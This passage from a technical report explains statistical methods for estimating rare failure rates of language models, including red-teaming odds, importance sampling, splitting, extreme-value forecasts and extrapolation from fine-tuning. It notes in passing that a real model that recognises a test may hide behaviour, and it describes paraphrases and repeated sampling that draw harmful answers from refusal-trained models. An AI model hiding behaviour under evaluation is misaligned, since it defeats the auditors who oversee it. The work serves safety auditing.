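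The value of an unsuccessful search depends instead on the two success rates in Kaur's red-teaming example, *q*<sub>1</sub> against bad models and *q*<sub>0</sub> against acceptable ones. After *n* independent campaigns that find nothing, the odds shift towards safety by a factor of

((1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>))<sup>*n*</sup>

The table applies this formula to invented success rates.

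| Success against bad models | Success against acceptable models | Shift after one failed campaign | Shift after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 times | 59,049 times |
| 50% | 10% | 1.8 times | 19 times |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 times | 7.6 times |
| 90% | 90% | none | none |

With the success rates in the first row, three failed campaigns would shift the odds by a factor of 729. Kaur's regulator needed 92,097 clean answers to shift them by a factor of 100. A good red team can therefore be far more efficient than random sampling, provided its success rates are known.

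To estimate *q*<sub>1</sub>, examiners need the kind of known-bad reference model that Kaur recommends as a control. In the running example, they could train a copy of the model to mishandle half of all emergencies and then ask red-teamers who don't know about the change to test it.

A few trials on a control give only a rough estimate of *q*<sub>1</sub>. If five out of five independent campaigns succeed, the examiners can say with 95% confidence only that *q*<sub>1</sub> is at least 55%. With *q*<sub>0</sub> at 10%, a failed campaign against the real model then shifts the odds by a factor of at least 2, whereas assuming a success rate of 90% would give a factor of 9.

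Kaur considers *q*<sub>0</sub> harder to estimate, since it requires a model that the examiners know to be acceptable. If they can only put an upper limit on *q*<sub>0</sub>, using that limit gives a cautious estimate of the evidence. The control may also be easier to make fail than the real model, because a defect added deliberately may be cruder than one that arises in training, and a real model that recognises the test may hide behaviour that the control would show.

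### Proving part of the input space safe

For some programs, engineers can replace most of the sampling with proof. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) combine random tests with a solver, a tool that checks logical statements automatically. The solver proves that the program behaves correctly on whole regions of its inputs, so engineers test only the rest.

If the unproven inputs make up a share *w* of use, and the program fails on a share *p*<sub>R</sub> of them, the overall failure rate is *w* × *p*<sub>R</sub>. To certify an overall limit *L*, the engineers therefore only need to show that *p*<sub>R</sub> is below *L*/*w*. By the rule of three, this takes about

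*n* = 3*w*/*L*

clean tests. For a limit of one failure in a billion runs, testing alone takes about 3 billion. If proof covers all but a thousandth of use, the number falls to 3 million, and if it covers all but a millionth, to 3,000. When the unproven share is smaller than the limit itself, the engineers need no tests at all.

In one of Ray and Thakkar's examples, a safety monitor can fail only when its input is 50 or more, which happens about once in 176 runs. The solver proves that all smaller inputs are safe. Testers can then concentrate on the larger inputs, where each test is 176 times as informative as a test on a random input. In an experiment on a program that classified server load, their tool reached a certified decision after about 520 runs, while plain sampling had not reached one after 200,000 when the failure rate was close to the limit. For failures more common than about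 1 in 100, plain sampling was more efficient.

The same arithmetic applies to the language model. If somebody could prove that the model never fails outside medical emergencies, about 30 answers to emergencies without a failure would be enough to certify an overall failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000.

Nobody can currently prove that about a large language model. Ray and Thakkar's tool works on programs with whole-number inputs, simple arithmetic and a precise definition of failure, and it requires the exact distribution of inputs in use. A language model performs billions of calculations to produce each word, users' questions change constantly, and no formula defines a dangerous answer. Randomness is a smaller obstacle, because the method can treat the random seed as another input.

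The tool often fails even on ordinary programs. Ray and Thakkar started with 601 programs from a software-verification competition and could evaluate 126. Among the others, 158 used features that the tool does not support and 147 ran past the time limit. The tool determined the exact failure rate for 59 of the 126.

Developers can still prove properties of the ordinary code around a language model. For example, a short program could answer every message containing certain phrases with a fixed reply that doctors have approved, and engineers could prove that the model never answers those messages. This might protect many people in an emergency, but an audit would still need almost as many samples. If the program handled four-fifths of emergencies, or 0.08% of use, the number of clean answers needed to certify an overall failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would fall only from 29,956 to about 29,930.

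## Estimating rare failure rates by importance sampling

In importance sampling, examiners draw inputs or answers from a proposal distribution, an altered distribution in which failures are common, and give each failure a weight that corrects for the alteration. They make the same kind of correction for a whole group when they audit emergencies separately, reading far more of them than real use would supply and then multiplying the failure rate they find by the emergencies' share of use. With a good proposal, 1,000 samples can be as informative as a million ordinary ones. But the proposal has to produce every important kind of failure, and the examiners cannot confirm from the samples that it does.

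### How the weights work

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of an outcome *x* in the original distribution, and *q*(*x*) its probability under the proposal. The outcome can be a question, an answer or both. The failure rate *p* is the sum of *p*(*x*) over all failures. The examiners draw *N* outcomes from the proposal, count each failure as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) and everything else as zero, and take the average:

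estimate of *p* = (1/*N*) Σ *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)/*q*(*x*<sub>i</sub>), summed over the failures in the sample

For example, if a failing answer has a probability of 1 in a million under the original distribution and 1 in 1,000 under the proposal, it turns up 1,000 times as often under the proposal, so each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repeated audits is the true failure rate. A failure *x* turns up with probability *q*(*x*) and then counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so the expected contribution of one sample is

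Σ *q*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) = *p*

with both sums over all failures. The proposal cancels out, provided that *q*(*x*) is above zero for every failure that the original distribution can produce. If the proposal never produces some failure, that failure drops out of the sum and the estimate is too low on average.

The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original distribution. Its probabilities would be *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*p* for failures and zero for everything else. Every sample would then have a weight of *p*, so a single sample would give *p* exactly. But nobody can build this proposal without already knowing *p* and which samples are failures.

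Real proposals only approximate the ideal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the resulting error into two parts. If a share *r* of the proposal's samples are failures, the variance of the estimate, divided by *p*<sup>2</sup>, is

(1/*N*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r*]

The first term shrinks as failures become more common under the proposal. In the second term, *D* measures how much the proposal distorts the mix of failures. *D* is zero if all failures keep their original proportions, and it grows quickly if the proposal undersamples some of them.

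### A proposal that works

Suppose a parent asks a model how much painkiller to give a child, and the model recommends a dangerous dose in 1 of every 10,000 answers to that question. Examiners who drew a plain sample of 1,000 answers would have a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

They instead sample from a version of the model altered to fail more often, which gives a dangerous dose 10% of the time. Suppose the alteration makes each dangerous answer 1,000 times as likely, so each failure has a weight of 0.001. The examiners expect 100 failures in 1,000 samples, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.001/1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

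The number of failures has a standard deviation of about 9.5. The estimate therefore has a relative standard error of about 9.5%, and about 95% of audits give an estimate between 0.8 and 1.2 in 10,000. The variance formula gives the same standard error, since *D* is zero and the square root of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) is 0.095. Plain sampling would need about 1.1 million answers to be as precise, more than 1,000 times as many as sampling from the proposal.

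### A proposal that misses most of the failures

Now suppose the dangerous answers are of two kinds. In 2 of every 100,000 answers the model confuses milligrams with millilitres, and in 8 of every 100,000 it gives the adult dose. The total is still 1 in 10,000. The proposal makes the unit error in 10% of its answers but gives the adult dose only once in a million, 80 times less often than the original model.

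In an audit of 1,000 samples, the examiners have a 99.9% chance of seeing no adult dose. They see about 100 unit errors, each with a weight of 0.0002, and report a failure rate of about 2 in 100,000, one-fifth of the true rate. Because the observed weights are all equal, the apparent error is again about 9.5%, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000.

The estimate is still unbiased, as the proof shows, because rare overestimates balance the many underestimates. About one audit in 1,000 includes an adult dose, which has a weight of 80 and raises the estimate to about 8%, or 800 times the true rate. The true standard error is about 25 times the failure rate, and the examiners would need about 64 times as many samples as with plain sampling to get the same precision.

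Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage and warn that examiners cannot rule it out by inspecting the weights they have observed. A common check is the effective sample size, which falls when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In the typical audit of the painkiller question, it would be as high as possible because all the observed failures have the same weight. It would drop sharply only after an adult dose appeared in the sample. Another check uses the fact that the weights of all samples, including harmless ones, should average 1. Missing the adult doses lowers that average by 0.00008, far less than the roughly 0.01 it varies by chance.

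The examiners can limit this error by drawing some of their samples from the original model. If they draw half from each version and calculate the weights from the combined distribution, no weight can exceed 2. Sampling an adult dose would then raise the estimate to about 20 times the true rate instead of 800 times. But in 96% of audits of 1,000 samples, the examiners would still miss the adult doses and report a fifth of the true rate.

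Angell and colleagues mix the two versions at each word rather than once per answer. Every possible answer can still be sampled, as the proof requires, but the maximum weight grows with the length of the answer. If the original model supplies 90% of each word's probability, a 100-word answer can have a weight of about 38,000 (1/0.9<sup>100</sup>).

To certify a limit on the failure rate, the examiners would need to know the largest weight, *c*, that any failure can have. If *n* samples from the proposal are all clean, the upper bound on the rate is 3*c*/*n*. With *c* = 0.01, 300 clean samples would certify a limit of 1 in 10,000, but the proposal would have to make every failure at least 100 times as common as in real use, including failures that nobody has thought of. In the painkiller example *c* is 80, so 300 clean samples would bound the rate at only 80%.

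A developer running a self-training loop might use the previous round's model as the proposal for the new one, since reviewers have already judged its answers. The weights are easy to calculate because both models assign a probability to each answer. But if the latest round taught the new model a dangerous answer that the old one almost never gave, the old sample probably won't contain it. The unknown *c* then has the same role as the limit on how much one round of training can raise the failure rate.

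Importance sampling does not correct a grader's mistakes either. On average, false alarms inflate the estimate as much as they do in plain sampling.

### Rare inputs

The painkiller question is an ordinary input to which the model rarely gives a dangerous answer. A failure can also be rare because its input is rare, as when a model always mishandles a question that one user in 10,000 asks. The overall failure rate accounts for both causes by multiplying each input's share of use by its elicitation probability (the chance that the model fails when it answers that input once) and summing over all inputs. Examiners need a proposal that changes the questions when the inputs are rare, and one that changes how the model answers when the outputs are rare.

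Researchers applied importance sampling to rare inputs before they applied it to chatbots. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used it on simulated driving and humanoid control. They used the failures of weaker agents to learn which starting situations were dangerous.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a language model would choose a particular word when given random inputs. They used three small models with one, two and four layers, and eight formulas for generating the inputs, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. The models always chose the most likely next word, so all the randomness came from the inputs. Wu and Hilton selected words with true rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, which they had measured by running each model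 on 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 (2<sup>16</sup>) model calls.

Two of their four methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling samples each input word more or less often, depending on how much that word tends to make the target more likely. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one word at a time, so it can find words that matter only in combination.

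The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary inputs, record its activations (the internal numbers it uses to calculate the next word) or the resulting word scores, and extrapolate to more extreme values. Gaussian Logit Difference assumes that the gap between the target word's score and the highest score roughly follows a bell curve. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each set of activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

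Suppose the model chooses the target word only when two unusual conditions coincide, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the conditions are independent, they coincide once in 100 million inputs. A sample of 65,000 inputs would contain each condition about six or seven times, but almost certainly no input with both. Recombining the samples produces about 43 artificial cases with both conditions, which the method can use to estimate the rate. If the conditions are not independent, the estimate will be wrong, for the same reason that engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two programs that fail on the same inputs.

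The table gives the average loss for each method. An exact estimate has a loss of 0, one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The first row uses the best single guess for all the words. It stands in for plain sampling, which would usually find nothing.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
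| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but only modestly. On the largest model, the best method's loss was the same as if every estimate had been 3.8 times too low, compared with 5.3 times for the single guess. Many raw estimates were zero, for which the loss is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true rates. A developer who doesn't know the true rates cannot make that adjustment, so these figures overstate the accuracy the methods would have in practice.

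Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a loss that also works for estimates of zero. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest words because their searches found no input that triggered those words. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest words. The ranking therefore depends on how the loss weighs the two errors. If it penalises underestimates heavily, as a safety audit might, Quadratic Logit Decomposition looks better.

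Wu and Hilton anticipated that searching for failures might not work. They imagined a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Importance sampling would estimate the probability of a chosen code as zero, because it could not find an input that produces that code. But the probability can be estimated by treating the codes as random. This is the main argument for continuing to work on activation extrapolation, even though that method did worse in their tests.

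Wu and Hilton also connect importance sampling with red-teaming, in which successful attacks do not by themselves reveal a failure rate. If examiners can calculate how much more often the red-teaming search picks each input than real use does, they can weight the successes accordingly and estimate the rate. Wu and Hilton could do this because they generated their inputs from a formula. Nobody has a formula for what users will ask, so they suggest generating the inputs with a separate language model, although the estimate would then apply to that model's imitation of users.

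### Rare outputs to a fixed input

For a fixed question, examiners with access to the model's probabilities can calculate the weights exactly. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these word probabilities. The weight is therefore also a product, so small differences compound. If the proposal makes every word of a failing answer 5% less likely than the original model does, a 100-word answer has a weight of about 170.

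Angell and colleagues first showed that checking one answer per request can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with its normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

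They then estimated the rate for each request by sampling from a version of the model made more prone to fail. For rates of about 1 in 10,000, they needed about 500 samples. Overall, the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This reduction is useful, but far smaller than the factor of 1,000 in the painkiller example, where every failure had the same weight. Making the modified model even more prone to fail doesn't necessarily help, because its harmful answers become more frequent but less like the original model's, which makes the weights more uneven.

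The comparison covers only failure rates that plain sampling could measure. It excludes requests for which 10,000 ordinary answers contained no harm, so it could not show whether the method works for much rarer failures. Some of the estimates are far below that range, including one of 5 in a trillion for a request to Microsoft's Phi-4. Such a low estimate could mean that the model almost never fails on the request, or that the proposal missed the way the model usually fails.

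A low failure rate for one wording of a request is also weak evidence of a low rate for another. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers rose from about 1 in a million to 19% under the worst paraphrase. Plain sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful answers. A developer therefore needs rates for many questions to estimate the risk in real use. Those rates can also be used to forecast the highest rate among new questions.

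Yang and colleagues tested much rarer outputs, with rates down to 1 in a billion. At that rate, plain sampling would need about 100 billion answers for a relative error of 10%. They avoided this by choosing events whose true rates they could calculate another way. In most tests, the event was a particular word appearing somewhere in the text. At each step of an ordinary answer, the model assigns that word some probability, even if it then picks another. Adding up these probabilities until the word first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's rate, so every answer contributes information even if the word never appears. For the rarest words, this method estimated the true rate to within about 1%.

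Their proposals are also versions of the model trained to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing too far from the original. The method adjusts the penalty during training according to how uneven the observed importance weights are. For words with rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after counting the computing needed to train the proposal.

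With GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI, each estimate needed only 128 samples after training. For words rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate on average. If an estimate of 1 in 10 million were 16 times too low, the true rate would be about 1 in 600,000. That precision can be enough to distinguish a risk of 1 in a billion from one of 1 in 100,000, but not to show that a model is just below a limit.

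The tests were also easier for the method than a safety audit would be, because Yang and colleagues knew exactly which word they were looking for and could push the model towards it directly. A dangerous dose can take many forms, and they stress that if the signal guiding the proposal misses some of these, the penalty will not recover them. The largest model they tested had about 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial system has.

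Examiners can also combine several proposals. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. They drew samples from several distributions, each tilted towards difficult text by a different amount, and combined the results using weights. To generate samples, they repeatedly cut a story at some point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the change. Because each change starts from the current story, the process can get stuck near one kind of failure. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on their own events, they found none rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

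### Continuing the runs closest to failure

Splitting lets examiners reach rare failures without changing the model. They run the model in stages, copy the unfinished runs that seem closest to failure, and continue from the copies. Suppose a failure requires four steps, and 1 in 10 of the runs that reach each step complete it. The failure rate is then 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 10,000. The examiners can estimate each step's probability from 1,000 partial runs and multiply the four estimates together. In the best case, these 4,000 partial runs give a relative error of about 19%. Plain sampling would need about 278,000 complete runs for the same precision.

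*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of splitting that tracks weights. Suppose the model starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few words, the method pauses and sorts them by how likely they seem to end in failure. Four seem more likely to fail and have a total weight of 0.04, while the other 96 have a total weight of 0.96. The method then gives each group 50 places. It fills the first group's places with copies of the four answers, each with a weight of 0.0008, and the second group's with 50 random draws from the 96, each with a weight of 0.0192. The original model continues all 100 answers, and the method repeats the process at later points. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that end in failure.

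Copying and dropping answers leaves each group's total weight unchanged, so the estimate is unbiased however the method sorts them, but poor sorting makes it imprecise. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small story-writing model that began toxic stories from one prompt about 1.2 times in 100,000. The best sorting, based first on the model's internal activations and later on a toxicity score, made the method about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Sorting by the toxicity score alone made it less than half as efficient, because the first few words of a story rarely show that it will turn toxic. Random sorting was even worse, and 91% of those runs gave an estimate of zero.

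Even the best version was imprecise. Across 40 runs of about 14,000 samples each, its estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the rate itself. Plain sampling would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 in 100,000. When Liu and colleagues ran the method of Angell and colleagues on the same prompt, the standard deviation was 3.7 in 100,000, worse than plain sampling. A rival team ran this test on one prompt and a tiny model, but it shows that a saving of 10 to 20 times is not guaranteed.

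Splitting has a clearer advantage when examiners change their definition of a failure. Liu and colleagues set up each method to estimate how often another story prompt led to highly toxic text, then lowered the threshold so that milder text also counted. The true rate of failures rose from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. When they reused the old samples, the two proposal-based methods gave estimates about 60% too low, because their proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories and under-covered the milder ones. The best versions of splitting stayed within about 2% of the reference rate. Anyone who widens a definition of harm after an audit should therefore build a new proposal before estimating the rate again.

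Wu and Hilton credit earlier work by Webb and colleagues with using splitting on image-recognition models, where small changes to an input are easy to make. Text cannot be changed gradually, so Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to rare inputs by working with activations instead. Their method starts from activations typical of ordinary inputs and moves them in stages towards values that would make the model choose the target word. It returned zero less often than importance sampling and overestimated less than Quadratic Logit Decomposition. But some of the extreme activations it reaches may not correspond to any text a user could type, so Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

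### Why finding more failures cannot certify a model

An importance sampling estimate can support a lower bound on the failure rate even if the proposal is poor. The estimate is never negative, and its average is at most the true rate. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it exceeds 20 times the true rate is therefore at most 5%. If the examiners get an estimate of 1 in 100, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 1 in 2,000. They could then reject the model if the limit on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. There is no matching upper bound, because a proposal that misses most failures can produce a very low estimate in nearly every audit.

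Nazeri and colleagues obtain a lower bound that does not depend on chance. They treat the possible answers to a fixed prompt as a tree that branches at every word. Their method guides generation towards harmful branches and adds up the original model's probabilities for the harmful answers it finds. If it finds a dozen different harmful answers whose probabilities total 3 in a million, then the model gives a harmful answer to that prompt at least 3 times in a million. The guidance can be crude because it affects only which answers the method finds, not the probabilities it adds up.

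The method is more efficient because it assumes that once part of an answer is harmful, every continuation is harmful too, so it can count a whole branch without following it to the end. This assumption suits an answer that has already revealed dangerous instructions, but it is less suitable for medical advice, where an answer that mentions a lethal dose to warn against it could count as harmful as soon as the dose appears.

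A longer search can only raise the lower bound. If the total passes 1 in 10,000 and the grader is right, the examiners have shown that the model exceeds that limit on this prompt. If the total stays at 3 in a million, the true rate could still be anything above that, because the search may have missed other harmful answers.

In principle, examiners could also use the same tree to find an upper bound by adding up the harmless answers, but they could never list enough of them. To certify a limit of 1 in 10,000, the listed answers would have to account for 99.99% of the probability. Even if every word in a 100-word answer had a probability of one half, the whole answer would have a probability of only about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. Nazeri and colleagues still rely on ordinary random samples for an upper bound. With their two-sided interval, certifying a limit of 1 in 10,000 for a single prompt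 takes about 37,000 clean answers.

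## Extrapolating to failures that no sample contains

Importance sampling still requires observed failures, although it draws them from an altered distribution. Extrapolation can forecast failures that nobody has seen. Examiners replace the yes-or-no verdict on each answer with a graded quantity, such as the probability that a question produces a bad answer. They measure how that quantity behaves within the sample and assume that the pattern continues beyond it. The forecast depends on that assumption, which the sample cannot confirm.

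### Accelerated life testing

Engineers often have to judge parts that last too long to test in normal use. *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 2* describes accelerated life testing, in which engineers put the parts under more stress than usual, such as extra heat or load, so that they fail sooner. They then extrapolate the results to normal conditions.

For heat, engineers commonly use the Arrhenius equation, which describes how chemical reactions speed up with temperature. A guide from the standards organisation ASTM applies it to find failure rates at the temperature of normal use. The number of hours of normal use that one hour in a hot oven represents is

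acceleration factor = exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*<sub>use</sub> − 1/*T*<sub>test</sub>)]

where the temperatures are in kelvin, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *E* is the activation energy, the energy the reaction needs to get started.

Suppose no part fails in 1,000 hours at 125 °C. If the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts, each of those hours counts as 938 hours at 25 °C, and the test represents 107 years of use. If it is 0.5 electronvolts, the test represents only 15 years. ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference* warns that when engineers assume an activation energy, they fix the acceleration factor by that assumption alone. This calculation also covers only failures that heat speeds up, so an oven test would reveal little about a joint that cracks from vibration.

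*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts accelerated stress testing to language models. Broadwater asks the model each question many times and, as one form of stress, raises the temperature, which makes its word choices more random. He doesn't assume that a model wears out, and he used the highest temperature only to calibrate the method because it may not represent normal use.

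For a single choice between two words, an exact law links the failure rates at different temperatures. Halving the temperature, for example, squares the odds of failure. But an answer may contain hundreds of choices, each affecting the next, and many different answers can count as failures. Nobody has established a law that converts a whole model's failure rate under stress into its rate in normal use, so researchers rely on patterns in the data, sometimes supported by statistical theory.

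### Forecasting the worst question

An audit that samples one answer to each of two questions may find no failures, even though one question has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a failure and the other has a 1 in a billion chance. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measure this chance, called the elicitation probability, for every question in an evaluation set. They then use the highest values to forecast the highest value among the many more questions that a deployed model will receive.

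They first convert each probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p* and has no upper limit, so extending a line through the scores can never produce a probability above 100%. If *S*(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ, the method assumes that among the highest scores

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. To forecast the worst of *n* questions, they find the score that one question in *n* exceeds:

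ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of questions divides −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 questions, 1 question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million (10<sup>−6</sup>), and the worst question has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>). Going from 1 question in 100 to 1 in 1,000 divides −log *p* by 1.5, from 6 to 4, so the forecast divides it by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase.

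| Number of questions | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst question | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

If the model answered each of the 1,000 questions once, the reviewers would almost certainly see no failure. Yet the forecast is that a deployment of a million questions will include one that the model gets dangerously wrong about once in 15 attempts. This forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the true factor were 1.3 instead of 1.5, the worst of 100,000 questions would have an elicitation probability of 1 in 230, and if it were 1.7, the probability would be 1 in 24.

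The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, which does for maximums what the central limit theorem does for averages. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three families of distribution. In the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding a high value falls exponentially, so its logarithm falls along a straight line. The theory does not show that these scores belong to the Gumbel family or that 1,000 questions are enough for the pattern to appear. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel family by analogy with training, because a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers train it for longer, and looking for the worst of *n* questions is, like training, a kind of search. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but experiments are needed to justify trusting it.

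In Jones and colleagues' main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 questions on each of 19 topics, all seeking information that a model should refuse to give. The researchers drew evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 questions from these and forecast the score of the worst question in deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models and the base versions of both. For comparison, they used a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

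The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast, and its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal. If the straight-line forecast's average error and its share within a factor of ten describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 questions to 1,000 cut the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

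The method can also forecast the chance that a model fails at least once when it answers every question once. This chance can be high even if no single question is very likely to cause a failure.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. A dangerous answer can take many forms, so in a smaller experiment Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions and checked for a keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the experiment required at least a million answers, far more than people could read.

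Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by estimating each question's elicitation probability with importance sampling. They also forecast the chance that the highest elicitation probability among new questions exceeds a given threshold, and their forecasts were close to the truth. However, the test was easy because they randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests to evaluation and the rest to deployment. Almost every request in the deployment set therefore also appeared in the evaluation set with different wording, and the deployment set was little more than twice as large.

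### Reversing the training that made failures rare

Developers often try to make a failure rarer by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate how rare the failure has become by reversing the change that fine-tuning made to the model. They exaggerate the reversal until failures are common, measure the failure rate at that point, and extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model.

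In the main example, the model Qwen3-8B writes a line of code that checks a secret token. The secure version takes the same time whatever the token is. The failure is an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the token. The model typically produces no failures in two thousand attempts, either before or after fine-tuning. Measuring both failure rates directly took a few hundred thousand attempts.

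At every word, both the original model and the fine-tuned one assign a probability to each possible next word. ALE combines them:

log *p*<sub>α</sub> = log *p*<sub>original</sub> + α(log *p*<sub>original</sub> − log *p*<sub>tuned</sub>) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Higher values push the model further from what fine-tuning taught it.

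To choose α, ALE samples answers at many values and measures how far the altered model has moved from the original, without grading the answers. It picks a value at which failures should be common but the failure rate is still rising steadily, before it levels off near 100%. A grader then judges a batch of 1,024 answers, all sampled at that value. In the example, α was 4.5 and 124 of the answers failed.

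The same batch also gives the slope. Because both models assign a probability to every word, examiners can calculate how quickly each failing answer becomes more likely as α rises. Reichherzer and colleagues prove that the average of these rates over the failing answers estimates the slope of the log failure rate at that point. ALE then extends a straight line with that slope to α = −1.

For example, suppose 10% of answers fail at α = 4, and the slope implies that each step back divides the failure rate by 5. The fine-tuned model is five steps away, so its estimated rate is 0.1/5<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 31,000. If the true divisor were 4, the rate would be about 1 in 10,000, and if it were 6, about 1 in 78,000.

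Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts on 41 targets, each the failure rate of one model on one task. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts on 37 of them, including failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. On the shorter tasks, finding the right α took an average of about 2,600 additional answers per target, none of which had to be judged. ALE improves on a method from Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which fits a line through judged answers at several values of α. With the same number of judged answers, that method's typical error was a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.35 for ALE.

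As a check, ALE also calculates an importance sampling estimate from the same batch. This estimate doesn't assume a straight line, but it can be far off when failures take several forms and the altered model rarely produces some of them. In one task that required a whole function, the true failure rate was 1.2 in 10,000. The extrapolated estimate was 1.3 times too high, while the importance sampling estimate was about 77 times too low. None of the failing programs in the direct count had appeared in the altered model's batch. In another task, the importance sampling estimate was 11 times too high.

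Extrapolation was also sometimes far off. Its estimate was about eight times too low for a failure rate of 8 in 100,000, and five times too high on another task. Reichherzer and colleagues also admit that an early, hand-fitted line in their main example succeeded partly by luck. Every target in the comparison had at least five failures in the direct count, so ALE's accuracy on much rarer failures remains untested.

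ALE needs the word probabilities of both models, which must divide text into the same units. It also needs a fine-tuning change that affects the failure. A developer running a self-training loop has access to these probabilities, since each round produces a new version of the same model. If a round had made a failure more common, the developer could exaggerate the change forwards instead of reversing it. ALE only estimates how often a model fails on prompts that somebody has already chosen. It could estimate the rate of dangerous answers to the painkiller question, but it would not find a rare question that nobody thought to test.

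### A failure with no warning nearby

Suppose another round of self-training changes the model with the 1,000 measured questions in only one way: it now always recommends a dangerous dose of one particular drug, which comes up once in 100,000 uses. An evaluation of 1,000 questions has a 99% chance of not including that drug. If it doesn't, the scores and the fitted line are the same as before, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 questions is still 1 in 60. But any question about the drug has an elicitation probability of 100%, and at a million uses a day the model recommends a dangerous dose about ten times a day.

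The main objection to using extrapolation for certification is that it cannot predict failures with isolated triggers. A typical question's score may be informative about slightly riskier questions of the same kind, but a failure of this sort does not affect the scores of other questions.

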